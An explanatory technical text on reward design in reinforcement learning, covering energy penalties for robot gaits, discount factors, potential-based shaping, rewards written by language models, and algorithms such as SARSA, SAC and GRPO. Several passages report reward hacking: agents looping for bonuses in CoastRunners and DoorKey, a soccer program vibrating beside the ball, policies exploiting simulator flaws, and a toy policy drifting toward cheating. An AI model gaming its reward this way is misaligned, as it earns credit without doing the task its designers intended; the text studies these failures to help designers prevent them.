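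In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) obtained several gaits from a single policy by penalising energy use per distance travelled instead of per second. As the commanded speed rose, the robot switched from a four-beat walk to a two-beat walk, then to a trot, and then to a trot with all four feet briefly off the ground. The reward also included terms for collisions, body tilt and rapid changes in action, because the energy term alone did not regulate the robot's behaviour well enough.

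In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of such a design by removing them one at a time. Their four-legged robot is rewarded for following speed commands and penalized for using mechanical power. Training enforces limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities without adding reward terms for them. When the robot exceeds a limit, training reduces the reward credited to that step and to later steps, as if the episode might have ended there. In the table, cost of transport is the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance.

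| Version | Cost of transport | Terrain level reached | Highest rate of limit violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.5% |
| No energy cost | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.9% |
| No operating limits | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |
| Limits as reward penalties | 0.34 | 3.01 | 1.9% |

The robot bounded when its reward had no energy penalty. Adding the penalty made it trot and use 76% less energy on flat ground, although it travelled slightly less far on difficult terrain. Without the operating limits, the policy exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and had the worst cost of transport of all, even though its reward still penalised power. An energy penalty therefore leads to an efficient gait only if the simulation rules out movements that a real robot couldn't make.

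The policy trained with the full design trotted at every speed, unlike the policy of Liang and colleagues. Kordos and colleagues suggest that this may be because their reward penalized power without dividing by distance. It's also possible that the trot was not the gait that used the least energy. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, trained one policy to perform 11 gaits on command and measured each on seven kinds of terrain. The trot used the least energy in only about a quarter of the combinations of speed and terrain, and on nearly flat ground walks, ambles and paces generally used less. The two projects used different controllers, so their measurements are not directly comparable.

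Bellegarda and Ijspeert also trained a policy that was free to coordinate its legs in any way. It was not the best on most of their measures, which suggests that such training can get stuck in a local optimum. When a policy learned to move and to choose a gait at the same time, it typically settled on a single gait. The researchers therefore taught the gaits first, then trained a second network to choose among them.

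### How far ahead the optimal policy looks

In Murphy's three-cell corridor, the discount factor γ only decided whether the direct route had an advantage, but it can also reverse the choice between two paths. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) give two small examples in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, the left path pays 10 at once, and the right path pays 200 after four further steps. The right path is worth 200γ⁴, which exceeds 10 when γ is above about 0.47. In the second, the left path again pays 10, but the right path pays 0, then 50, then −50. The right path is now worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain.

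A common rule of thumb is that an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The length of this horizon in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. Kordos and colleagues used γ = 0.99 with 50 decisions per second, which gives a horizon of 2 seconds. Fu and colleagues used γ = 0.998 with 100 decisions per second, which gives 5 seconds. Doubling the control frequency without changing γ halves the horizon in seconds.

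Sometimes γ appears directly in the optimal rule. *Why wait?* (2026) considers an agent that uses up part of a stock at each step, while the remainder grows by a factor A. If the reward is the logarithm of the amount used, the optimal policy is to use the same fraction of the stock, 1 − γ, at every step, so each step multiplies the stock by γA. With growth of 5% per step, an agent with γ = 0.9 runs the stock down, while an agent with γ = 0.99 lets it grow.

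Even a γ very close to 1 can be too low to make a larger, later reward worth the wait. If a reward of 2 takes 10 steps longer to reach than a reward of 1, γ must exceed 0.933 for the larger reward to be preferred. If it takes 1,000 steps longer, γ must exceed 0.9993. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold below 1, above which the set of optimal policies no longer changes. But the threshold can be extremely close to 1, and *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) shows that choosing a sufficiently high γ can be arbitrarily hard even in simple problems.

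A high γ can also make learning harder. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 items on a grid and scored each agent by its undiscounted total reward. Agents trained with discount horizons of 16 to 32 steps scored best, even though γ = 1 would have made the training objective the same as the score. The experiment measured what the agents learned, so it does not show that the optimal policy under a short horizon is better than the one under a long horizon.

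Discounting can be useful when a designer wants a task done quickly. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models that write out their reasoning before answering mathematics questions. A correct answer earned a reward of γ^K, where K is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the reasoning. They prove that for γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy is as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate policies, has the shortest successful answers on average.

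How close γ must be to 1 depends on the accuracy and length of the alternatives. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 95% of the time and takes 200 tokens, and another is right 90% of the time and takes 100. At γ = 0.9999, the expected discounted reward is 0.931 for the first and 0.891 for the second. At γ = 0.999, the rewards are 0.778 and 0.814, so the shorter, less accurate way is optimal. The two are equal at about γ = 0.9995. In the experiments, Qwen2.5 7B kept its accuracy of 91.1% on a set of school mathematics problems, while its average answer shrank from 218 tokens to 170. A smaller γ shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues therefore chose the lowest γ at which training accuracy was still as good as without discounting.

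### Weighing the terms of a reward

When a reward is a weighted sum, only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is optimal. The optimum can change abruptly as a ratio changes. Consider a simplified version of the reward of Kordos and colleagues, for a robot that should walk at 1 metre per second:

reward = exp(−(v − 1)²/0.25) − λ × power

Suppose walking takes 100 joules per metre at any speed v, so the power is 100v watts. With λ = 0.005, the best speed is 0.94 metres per second, because going slightly slower loses little tracking reward and saves energy. As λ rises, the best speed falls gradually to about 0.86. At λ ≈ 0.0105, it drops to zero, because standing still earns more than walking at any speed.

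Liang and colleagues observed something similar in trained policies. With an energy weight of 0, their robot bounced along at all speeds. With a weight of 1.0, it changed gait as it sped up. With a weight of 1.5, it stood still when the commanded speed was above 1.9 metres per second. A designer can check for this failure in advance by calculating the reward a robot would get for standing still.

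The choice of reward term matters as much as its weight. Bellegarda and Ijspeert trained three gait-choosing networks on the same course, each to minimise a different quantity. On fairly flat ground, the network that minimised power favoured a walk, the one that minimised rotation of the body favoured a trot, and the one that minimised joint acceleration favoured an amble. A designer who wants a trot therefore may not get one from an energy term.

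Some requirements are poorly suited to weighted reward terms. A torque limit is a fixed property of a motor, but a penalty lets the policy exceed it whenever doing so increases the other reward terms enough. When Kordos and colleagues expressed their limits as penalties, only one of the three penalty weights they tried led to a stable trot, and that version broke the torque limit about 15 times as often as the full design.

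A weight may also change during training, as in the work of Ahn and colleagues. Kordos and colleagues raised the energy weight gradually over 12,000 rounds. Only the final weight determines which policy is optimal at the end, so the designer can choose that weight to suit the intended behaviour and use the schedule to keep the agent exploring.

### Solving a simplified model before training

Designers can carry out these calculations on a small model before they train anything. Suppose a motorised slider should move along a rail to a mark. Its distance from the mark is x metres, and its action is its velocity a, at most 1 metre per second in either direction. The reward per second is −x² − wa², without discounting. Near the mark, the optimal value function is −√w x². Its slope gives k = −2√w x, and the rule a = k/(2w) then gives

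a = −x/√w

up to the speed limit. The optimal speeds in metres per second are:

| Weight w | 0.05 m from the mark | 0.2 m | 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three rewards contain a quadratic cost, but under the last one the slider travels at full speed until it is 5 centimetres from the mark. A designer who wanted a gradual approach would know before training that w was too small.

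The discount factor and the cost also interact in this model. With a cost of w|a| instead of the quadratic one, and the future discounted at a rate ρ per second, a slider that rests at distance x loses x²/ρ in total. Moving closer reduces this loss by 2x/ρ per metre but costs w per metre, so the optimal policy is to stop at a distance of ρw/2. With 50 decisions per second and γ = 0.99, ρ is about 0.5, and for w = 1 the slider stops 25 centimetres short. Raising γ to 0.998 reduces the gap to 5 centimetres. More training would not close the gap, because stopping there is optimal.

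Most models have no formula for the optimal policy, but value iteration on a grid can solve systems with two or three state variables, as it did for the pendulum. The designer can then run the same structural tests on the computed policy as on a trained one, and repeat the calculation for several values of γ and the reward weights. A simplified model leaves out many real features, such as slipping feet or delayed sensors, so it's more useful for rejecting a reward than for approving one.

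A simplified model of a legged robot may still be too large to solve, but a designer can compare a few candidate behaviours. Fu and colleagues programmed a walk, a trot and a bounce by hand and plotted the energy each used per metre against speed. The walk used the least energy at low speeds, the trot at medium speeds and the bounce at high speeds, so a policy that minimised energy should change gait as it speeds up. When they trained one policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds where the bounce would have used less energy. The bounce would already have earned more reward there, so they kept the reward and changed the training. The new policy first imitated three policies, each trained at a single speed, and then continued learning by reward. It switched smoothly between the gaits.

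## Adding shaping terms without changing the intended policy

An agent can fail to learn from a reward even when the reward's optimal policy is the intended one. Suppose a robot receives a reward only after it has found a key, unlocked a door and reached a goal on the other side. If it moves at random, it may never reach the goal, and an agent that always receives zero reward cannot tell good actions from bad ones. Designers therefore add shaping terms, such as a small bonus for picking up the key. The agent trains on the sum of these terms and the task reward, which is the reward for doing the job itself, but this sum may have a different optimal policy from the task reward alone.

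### How a bonus can replace the task

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to reach a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point, because part of every circle leads towards the goal.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a soccer program by David Andre and Astro Teller that was rewarded for touching the ball because possession matters in the game. The program learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

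In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) reports that an agent trained on the game circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players on average. The bonuses were already part of the game, but as in the other two cases, the agent could repeatedly collect rewards meant to encourage progress without making progress.

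A short calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose an agent can step back and forth between two states, A and B, and earns a bonus of 1 whenever it steps from A to B. Reaching the goal pays 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, going round the loop forever is worth

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50

The loop is therefore worth five times as much as the goal, even if the goal is only one step away. Looping for a while and then going to the goal is also worse than looping forever. Going straight to a neighbouring goal becomes optimal only if the bonus is below about 0.2. The loop's value depends heavily on the discount factor, and at γ = 0.9 it is only 5.3.

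### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of shaping term that removes the profit from every such loop. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state seems. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a more promising state usually brings a bonus, and a move back costs roughly the same amount. To see the effect on the whole return, add up the discounted terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

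[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps only the two ends of this telescoping sum remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first part shrinks to zero as T grows, and the shaping terms add only −Φ(s₀) to the return. Since the agent does not choose its starting state, every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The same argument applies from any later state, so the optimal action values become Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state leaves the best action unchanged.

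In the loop between A and B, the two steps now earn

[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(A) − Φ(B)] = (γ² − 1)Φ(A)

With Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 3, the step to B gives a shaping reward of 0.97 and the step back gives −1.02, so the agent loses about 0.04 per loop. If Φ(A) is negative, each loop gives a small positive reward, but the agent still does better by going to the goal. Looping forever gives −Φ(A) in total, while a direct route gives the same −Φ(A) from shaping plus the 10 for the goal.

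Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping term depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and is not potential-based, then it changes the optimal policy for some choice of transition probabilities and task reward. Such a term may still be safe in a particular task, but the designer has to establish this from the details of that task.

### Conditions that are easy to break

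The proof assumed that the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes. This fails when an episode ends after a few steps, so the usual rule is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Suppose an agent can leave a maze by either of two equally distant doors, one worth 5 and the other worth 10. If the first door has a potential of 8 and the second a potential of 0, the first appears to be worth 13 and becomes the better choice. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) also sets the potential to zero when a time limit ends an episode, because there is no next step in which to subtract it.

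The shaping term must also use the same γ as the return. Rewarding the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), can let the agent increase its return by moving in a loop. For example, if γ is 0.99 and states A and B have potentials of 0 and 10, the agent gains 10 by moving to B and loses 10 by moving back, but the loss comes one step later and counts for only 9.9. The loop therefore yields a net gain of 0.1, and repeating it forever adds about 5 to the return.

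The potential may depend on the state but not on the action. With a potential Φ(s, a), the shaping terms would leave a sum of −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The potential may change over time if each step uses the departure state's potential at the time of departure and the arrival state's potential at the time of arrival, so that successive terms still cancel. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a replay buffer, a store of past steps that many algorithms reuse, can break this pairing. If the program recomputes the arrival potential of an old step but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the potential-based form, but the agent then trains on a reward that changes whenever the potential does.

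### Why learning can still fail

The theorem is about optimal policies, but training often ends at a suboptimal one, so two rewards with the same optimal policy can lead to very different results.

For a table, the effect of shaping on learning is known exactly. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping term and starts with every entry at zero. The other receives only the task reward but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). The update for the shaped agent is proportional to

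reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

For the other agent, Φ(s′) is already part of the next state's value and Φ(s) is already part of the current entry, so the update is the same. If both agents have the same experience, their tables always differ by Φ(s). They also choose the same actions under any rule that depends only on differences between action values, such as taking the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. In a table, potential-based shaping therefore acts like a choice of initial values, which later experience can correct. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks.

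If shaping acts like a choice of initial values, the agent's existing initial values should matter too. Müller and Kudenko showed that they do in a task where the agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid. They used the optimal value function as the potential, which should be the best possible guidance because the best action in each state then earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action earns less. With all table entries starting at 1 or at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at zero worked quickly but took longer to become stable, and a slightly pessimistic start fixed that problem.

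Their explanation follows from the first update. If every entry starts at q₀, trying an action raises its value only when

shaped reward > (1 − γ)q₀

At γ = 0.95 and q₀ = 1, the threshold is 0.05. Even the best action earns only zero, so trying any action lowers its value, and the agent moves on to actions it has not tried. With q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.05. Some wrong moves earn more than that, so their values rise and the agent may keep repeating them.

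Müller and Kudenko corrected the mismatch by changing the potential instead of the neural network's initial outputs, which are difficult to choose. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to the reward of every ordinary step. If the reward for each step is normally r, b should be (1 − γ)q₀ − r. In the grid with a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when b had this value.

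The shift also changes the reward for ending an episode, because terminal states keep a potential of zero. In a version of the grid where every step gives a reward of -1, b is about 1 and the shift lowers the other potentials by about 20, so entering a terminal state gives an immediate bonus of about 20. Reaching the time limit also gave this bonus, and some runs learned to return to a place where time had once run out. Runs with the correct b either converged very quickly or did not converge.

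The researchers then trained DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on two standard control problems. In simulated CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step, shifts of zero or below led to faster learning than no shaping. With shifts above zero, the agent dropped the pole almost immediately, probably because it received a bonus for ending the episode. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and loses 1 per step, only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 worked best. All these shifts have the same optimal policies in theory, so the differences came entirely from learning.

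Bahrpeyma describes a wider gap between the proofs and current practice. The theorems cover the decision problem but not the behaviour of a network that learns from its own estimates and from replayed data while the shaping term changes. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, for example, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a scale η, as the potential. They prove that the tabular version converges when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), an upper limit of about 0.005 at γ = 0.99, but the best overall scale across 40 Atari games was about 2. The proof gives a sufficient condition, so larger scales may also converge, but nobody has shown that they do.

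### A shaped cost on a real cart and pole

Shaping without any guarantee can work well. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, trained a real machine to swing up a pole and balance it. They used costs, which the agent minimises, instead of rewards. Under the shaped cost, each step normally cost 0.01, but near the centre of the track the cost fell smoothly to zero as the pole approached upright. Under the unshaped cost, a step was free inside a target area and cost 0.01 everywhere else. They ran each version five times:

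| | Shaped cost | Unshaped cost |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mean episodes until the best policy | 93 | 162 |
| Mean steps to bring the pole up and keep it there | 66 | 68 |
| Mean deviation from upright while balancing | 1.6° | 2.2° |

The averages for the unshaped cost leave out the failed run, which never found the target area in 300 episodes. The other four runs first found it at around episodes 45, 70, 145 and 210 and then improved quickly. When the researchers added a single recorded success to the initial data, two more runs with the unshaped cost found their best policies after 72 and 107 episodes. The shaped cost evidently helped mainly by leading the agent to the target for the first time.

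The comparison also shows that a different optimum can be an advantage. Under the unshaped cost, any angle within about 66 degrees of upright is equally good, so the agent has no direct reason to hold the pole straight. The shaped cost directly rewards holding it straight, which probably explains part of the better balancing. Lange and colleagues found no measurable slowing of the swing-up, though with five runs they could have missed a small effect.

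In almost all of these runs, the agent went through a phase of spinning the pole round and round before learning to catch it. More training removed the spinning in these experiments, but a designer who stopped too early would have seen a quite different policy and could have suspected a fault in the shaping term.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write code for shaping terms from a task description, and their mistakes resemble those of human designers. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with such rewards on nine grid puzzles and four simulated robot tasks. They found two common faults. One was "reward flooding", in which frequent small bonuses outweigh the reward for finishing. The other was code that gets details of the environment wrong, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. A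 rarer fault was a bonus too small to have any effect.

One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward in DoorKey, a puzzle where it must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. The loop calculation predicts this, because at γ = 0.99 a reward of 0.02 per step has a discounted total of up to 2, while finishing gives at most 1.

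Wang and colleagues tried to repair such rewards automatically. They trained an agent for 500 episodes and gave the language model the code, the results and a warning about any suspected fault, then asked for a revision. They repeated this up to three times before the full training run. The program suspected that the agent was exploiting the bonus if the mean shaped reward was above 0.5 while the agent solved the task less than 20% of the time. These are the success rates for four of the puzzles, with rewards written by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5:

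| Puzzle | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped greatly where the agent had to complete several steps in order, but made the results worse in LavaGap and FourRooms, where the unshaped agent already succeeded fairly often. The 58.3% average for DoorKey combines good rewards with useless ones. The researchers trained agents on each of five generated rewards with five random seeds and attributed 96% of the variation in success to the choice of reward, so running the same faulty reward with more seeds would have achieved little.

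The gains from revision in the table are hard to interpret because the revised rewards were also written with better instructions. In a fairer test, the models had the same full description of the environment and list of common faults on the first attempt. Three models then solved DoorKey between 79% and 99.5% of the time on that attempt. Revision brought no statistically clear improvement in any of the six comparisons across the three models and two puzzles. Much of the benefit may therefore come from clear instructions.

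The automatic warning could also make the reward worse. Two of the robot tasks reward running speed and do not define success, so the program recorded a high reward and a success rate of zero, and issued the warning every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose asking the language model for a progress score instead of reward code and using the score as the potential. A wrong score could slow learning but not change the optimal policy. They confirmed this on a problem with three states, using potentials up to 20 times as large as the task reward, but have not yet shown that the method speeds up learning.

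Their formula needs one correction. Each state's score depends on the current subgoal, such as "open the door". When a step changes the subgoal, the shaping term still scores both the departure and arrival states under the old one. The next step then subtracts the arrival state's score under the new subgoal, so the two scores don't cancel, and the difference amounts to a bonus for completing a subgoal. Scoring the arrival state under the new subgoal would restore the guarantee.

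### Fading the bonus out

A designer can also use any bonus at the start and reduce it to zero during training. The bonus then does not affect which policy is optimal at the end, but the agent may not keep what it has learned.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires a long series of correct moves before the player scores. The agent received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. When the bonus faded to zero by halfway through training, the agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as that point approached and never recovered. The task reward alone was apparently too rare to sustain the behaviour. Fading the bonus should be safer when the agent already reaches the goal regularly, as the cart-and-pole agent did after its first successes.

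Potential-based versions of the same bonus did no better. One method lets the agent collect bonuses throughout an episode and subtracts them all at the end. Because of discounting, the deduction for each bonus has to grow with the delay. At γ = 0.99, a bonus from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction about 23,000 times as large. The agent never scored a point with this method. Subtracting each bonus one step after the agent received it avoided such large deductions, but the agent still scored less than with the unmodified bonus.

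Forbes and colleagues then developed a method that adjusts a bonus only where it would change whether an action looks better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. A version that phased in this correction scored significantly higher than the unmodified bonus. But its guarantee is weaker than that of Ng, Harada and Russell, because it depends on the agent's value estimates being accurate and on training settling at a stable policy.

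### Requiring improvement on the task

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) replaces the guarantee about the optimal policy with a weaker requirement. Its method, HEPO, trains two policies side by side. The first maximises only the heuristic reward, meaning the designer's shaping terms. The second maximises the sum of the heuristic and task rewards, under the constraint that it does at least as well on the task as the first policy.

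To enforce this, the program trains the second policy on

(1 + α) × task reward + heuristic reward

The weight α rises while this policy does worse on the task than the heuristic policy. It falls while this policy does better, but never below zero. Each policy collects half of the data and both learn from all of it, so the method needs no more experience than ordinary training.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully engineered heuristic rewards. HEPO did best overall and had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. A method that fades out the heuristic reward did better than training on the task reward alone, but not better than training on the heuristic reward alone. Potential-based shaping did not improve on the task reward alone.

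They also asked twelve graduate students to write heuristic rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Some of these had badly chosen weights, and two rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained with the expert reward, the typical scores were:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Heuristic reward only | 0.44 |
| Fading heuristic | 0.00 |
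| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 |
| HEPO | 0.94 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee of an unchanged optimum "rarely holds in practice", but their results show only that the agents failed to learn a good policy, which can happen when the optimum is unchanged. The test was also hard for potential-based shaping because it used the heuristic reward itself as the potential. The designers had written those rewards for the agent to maximise directly, and a reward that works well that way may be a poor potential. The heuristic rewards could also depend on the action, in which case the theorem does not apply.

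HEPO's constraint is useful only when maximising the heuristic leads to at least some success on the task. In the example of the loop between A and B, a policy trained only on the bonus would loop forever and earn no task reward. The second policy would then satisfy the constraint even if it also earned nothing, so α would not rise, and the sum of the rewards would still favour the loop (50 against 10).

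With potential-based shaping, going to the goal would be optimal in this example from the start, although a poor potential could make the agent slow to learn it. Fading the bonus would also make going to the goal optimal once the bonus was small enough, but an agent that had spent its training in the loop might never have seen the goal. A designer can sometimes avoid choosing between these methods by leaving the reward alone and putting the prior knowledge into the policy, for instance as an offset added to its actions. With any of these methods, the program should record the task reward separately during training, because the total reward can rise whether the agent is learning the task or collecting the bonus.

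## Choosing the learning algorithm

Two agents trained on the same reward with different algorithms can learn different policies. Sometimes each algorithm finds the best policy for a slightly different objective. In other cases the objective is the same, but the updates strengthen whatever the agent already does often.

### Walking along a cliff

The standard example comes from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). An agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten cells between the corners are a cliff. Each step earns −1, but a step into the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are not discounted. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. During training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and picks one of the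 four directions at random the other 10% (ε = 0.1).

SARSA keeps a table of action values, as Q-learning does, but moves each entry towards a different target:

Q-learning: reward + max Q(x′, a′)

SARSA: reward + Q(x′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning is off-policy, so it calculates its targets as if the agent will act perfectly from the next cell onwards. Its values therefore leave out the risk of a random step over the edge. The edge route then has the highest value, so the agent learns to take it.

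SARSA is on-policy, so its values reflect how the agent currently behaves, including its random steps. One action in forty is a random step down, which adds up to an expected penalty of about 25 over ten edge cells. Walking one row higher adds only two steps, so SARSA learns to keep away from the edge. While both agents are still exploring, SARSA also gets more reward, because Q-learning falls off in roughly one crossing in five. A UBC lecture (2021) gives a similar result on another small grid, where a SARSA agent that acts greedily 80% of the time learns a detour around a penalty of −100.

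As ε falls to zero, the next action is almost always the best one, so the two targets become the same and SARSA moves to the edge too. By the estimate above, SARSA switches at an ε of about 0.8%, where the expected penalties shrink to the penalty for two steps. ε has to fall slowly, though, or the agent may stop trying the edge before its values there have recovered.

SARSA's detour wastes steps if the finished controller will never act at random. If the real machine sometimes slips, the designer can include slips in the simulator, and Q-learning will also keep away from the edge. This is safer than using exploration noise in place of slips, since the two may differ considerably in size.

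### Rewarding randomness

In the cliff problem, randomness is only a means of exploring. Some algorithms, including SAC, make it part of the objective. They maximise the expected return plus α times the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. (This α is a weight, often called the temperature, and has nothing to do with the step size.) In a single state, the agent chooses probabilities π(a) that add up to 1 and maximise

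Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so Q(a) − α log π(a) must be the same for every action. This gives

π(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)/α)

Suppose two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.9. At α = 0.1, the ratio of their probabilities is e¹ ≈ 2.7, so the agent takes the better action about 73% of the time. At α = 0.01, the ratio is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and the policy is almost deterministic. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten, although it would not change an ordinary optimal policy.

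Whether a policy passes a structural test can depend on how the agent picks its actions. A stock-ordering agent might follow a base-stock rule perfectly if it always places the most probable order, but break the rule every few days if it samples its orders.

The entropy term also affects which states the agent seeks, because Q includes expected future entropy bonuses. A state with n equally good actions gains α log n in value. For example, an agent might choose between a narrow passage where only one action works, worth 1.0, and an open room with ten actions worth 0.9 each. At α = 0.1, the room is worth 0.9 + 0.23 = 1.13, so the agent prefers it. At α = 0.01, the room is worth 0.92, so the agent takes the passage. Like SARSA, an agent with a high temperature avoids places where it would have to act precisely.

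Language models often train with a related penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference policy, which is typically the model before training. The same derivation then gives probabilities proportional to

π_ref(a) × exp(Q(a)/β)

If the reference model chooses the better of the two actions 10% of the time, the optimal policy chooses it only 23% of the time at β = 0.1, but over 99.9% of the time at β = 0.01. For problems with automatically checked answers, Liu and colleagues set β to zero. The optimum then no longer depends on the starting model, although the starting model still affects the course of training.

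### Why common behaviour becomes more common

A softmax policy gives each action a parameter θ and chooses action i with probability πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σ exp(θⱼ). The gradient of the expected reward with respect to θᵢ is

πᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

The first factor appears because an agent can only learn from actions it takes. The second factor is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average.

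Suppose a policy chooses between two actions that earn 1 and 0, and picks the better one with probability p. The policy gradient for the better action is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 1%. If training follows the exact gradient, going from 1% to 50% takes about eight times as long as going from 10% to 50%. Q-learning with a table of action values has no such factor, and its greedy policy switches to a rare but better action as soon as the agent has tried it often enough for its estimated value to be the higher one.

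Adding a third action shows what happens when two actions are equally good. Suppose A and B both earn 1, C earns 0, and the policy starts with A at 20%, B at 10% and C at 70%. A and B have the same advantage, but A's parameter grows twice as fast because the policy chooses A twice as often. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A is at about 92% and B at about 7%. The ratio of A to B has risen from two to one to fourteen to one, even though both earn the same reward.

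Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, proves that this ratio always grows when training follows the exact gradient. In its simulations with small batches, runs that started with A and B equally likely ended with very different mixtures, depending on which action the agent tried first. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the spread. Geodesic presents this as a toy model and does not claim that language models behave the same way.

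The starting policy is therefore part of what a designer specifies. If two solutions earn the same reward, training will probably produce the one that was more common at the start, so it helps to make the intended one common first, for example by imitation, as Fu and colleagues did with their robot gaits. This has less effect when the unintended solution earns more reward. In Geodesic's simulations, a policy that started with little tendency to cheat first learned the honest solution, but still shifted towards cheating with longer training.

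### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Policy gradients without a critic dominate current reinforcement learning for language models, while value-based methods remain largely unexplored, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Each token is an action, and the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete.

A widely used algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO computes

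advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and applies this number to every token in the answer. It then averages over the tokens of each answer and finally over the answers.

Liu and colleagues showed that averaging over tokens introduces a bias. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token of the short answer receives a push of −0.01 and each token of the long one only −0.001. Training discourages the long answer much less, so wrong answers tend to become longer. Among right answers, training encourages short ones more than long ones.

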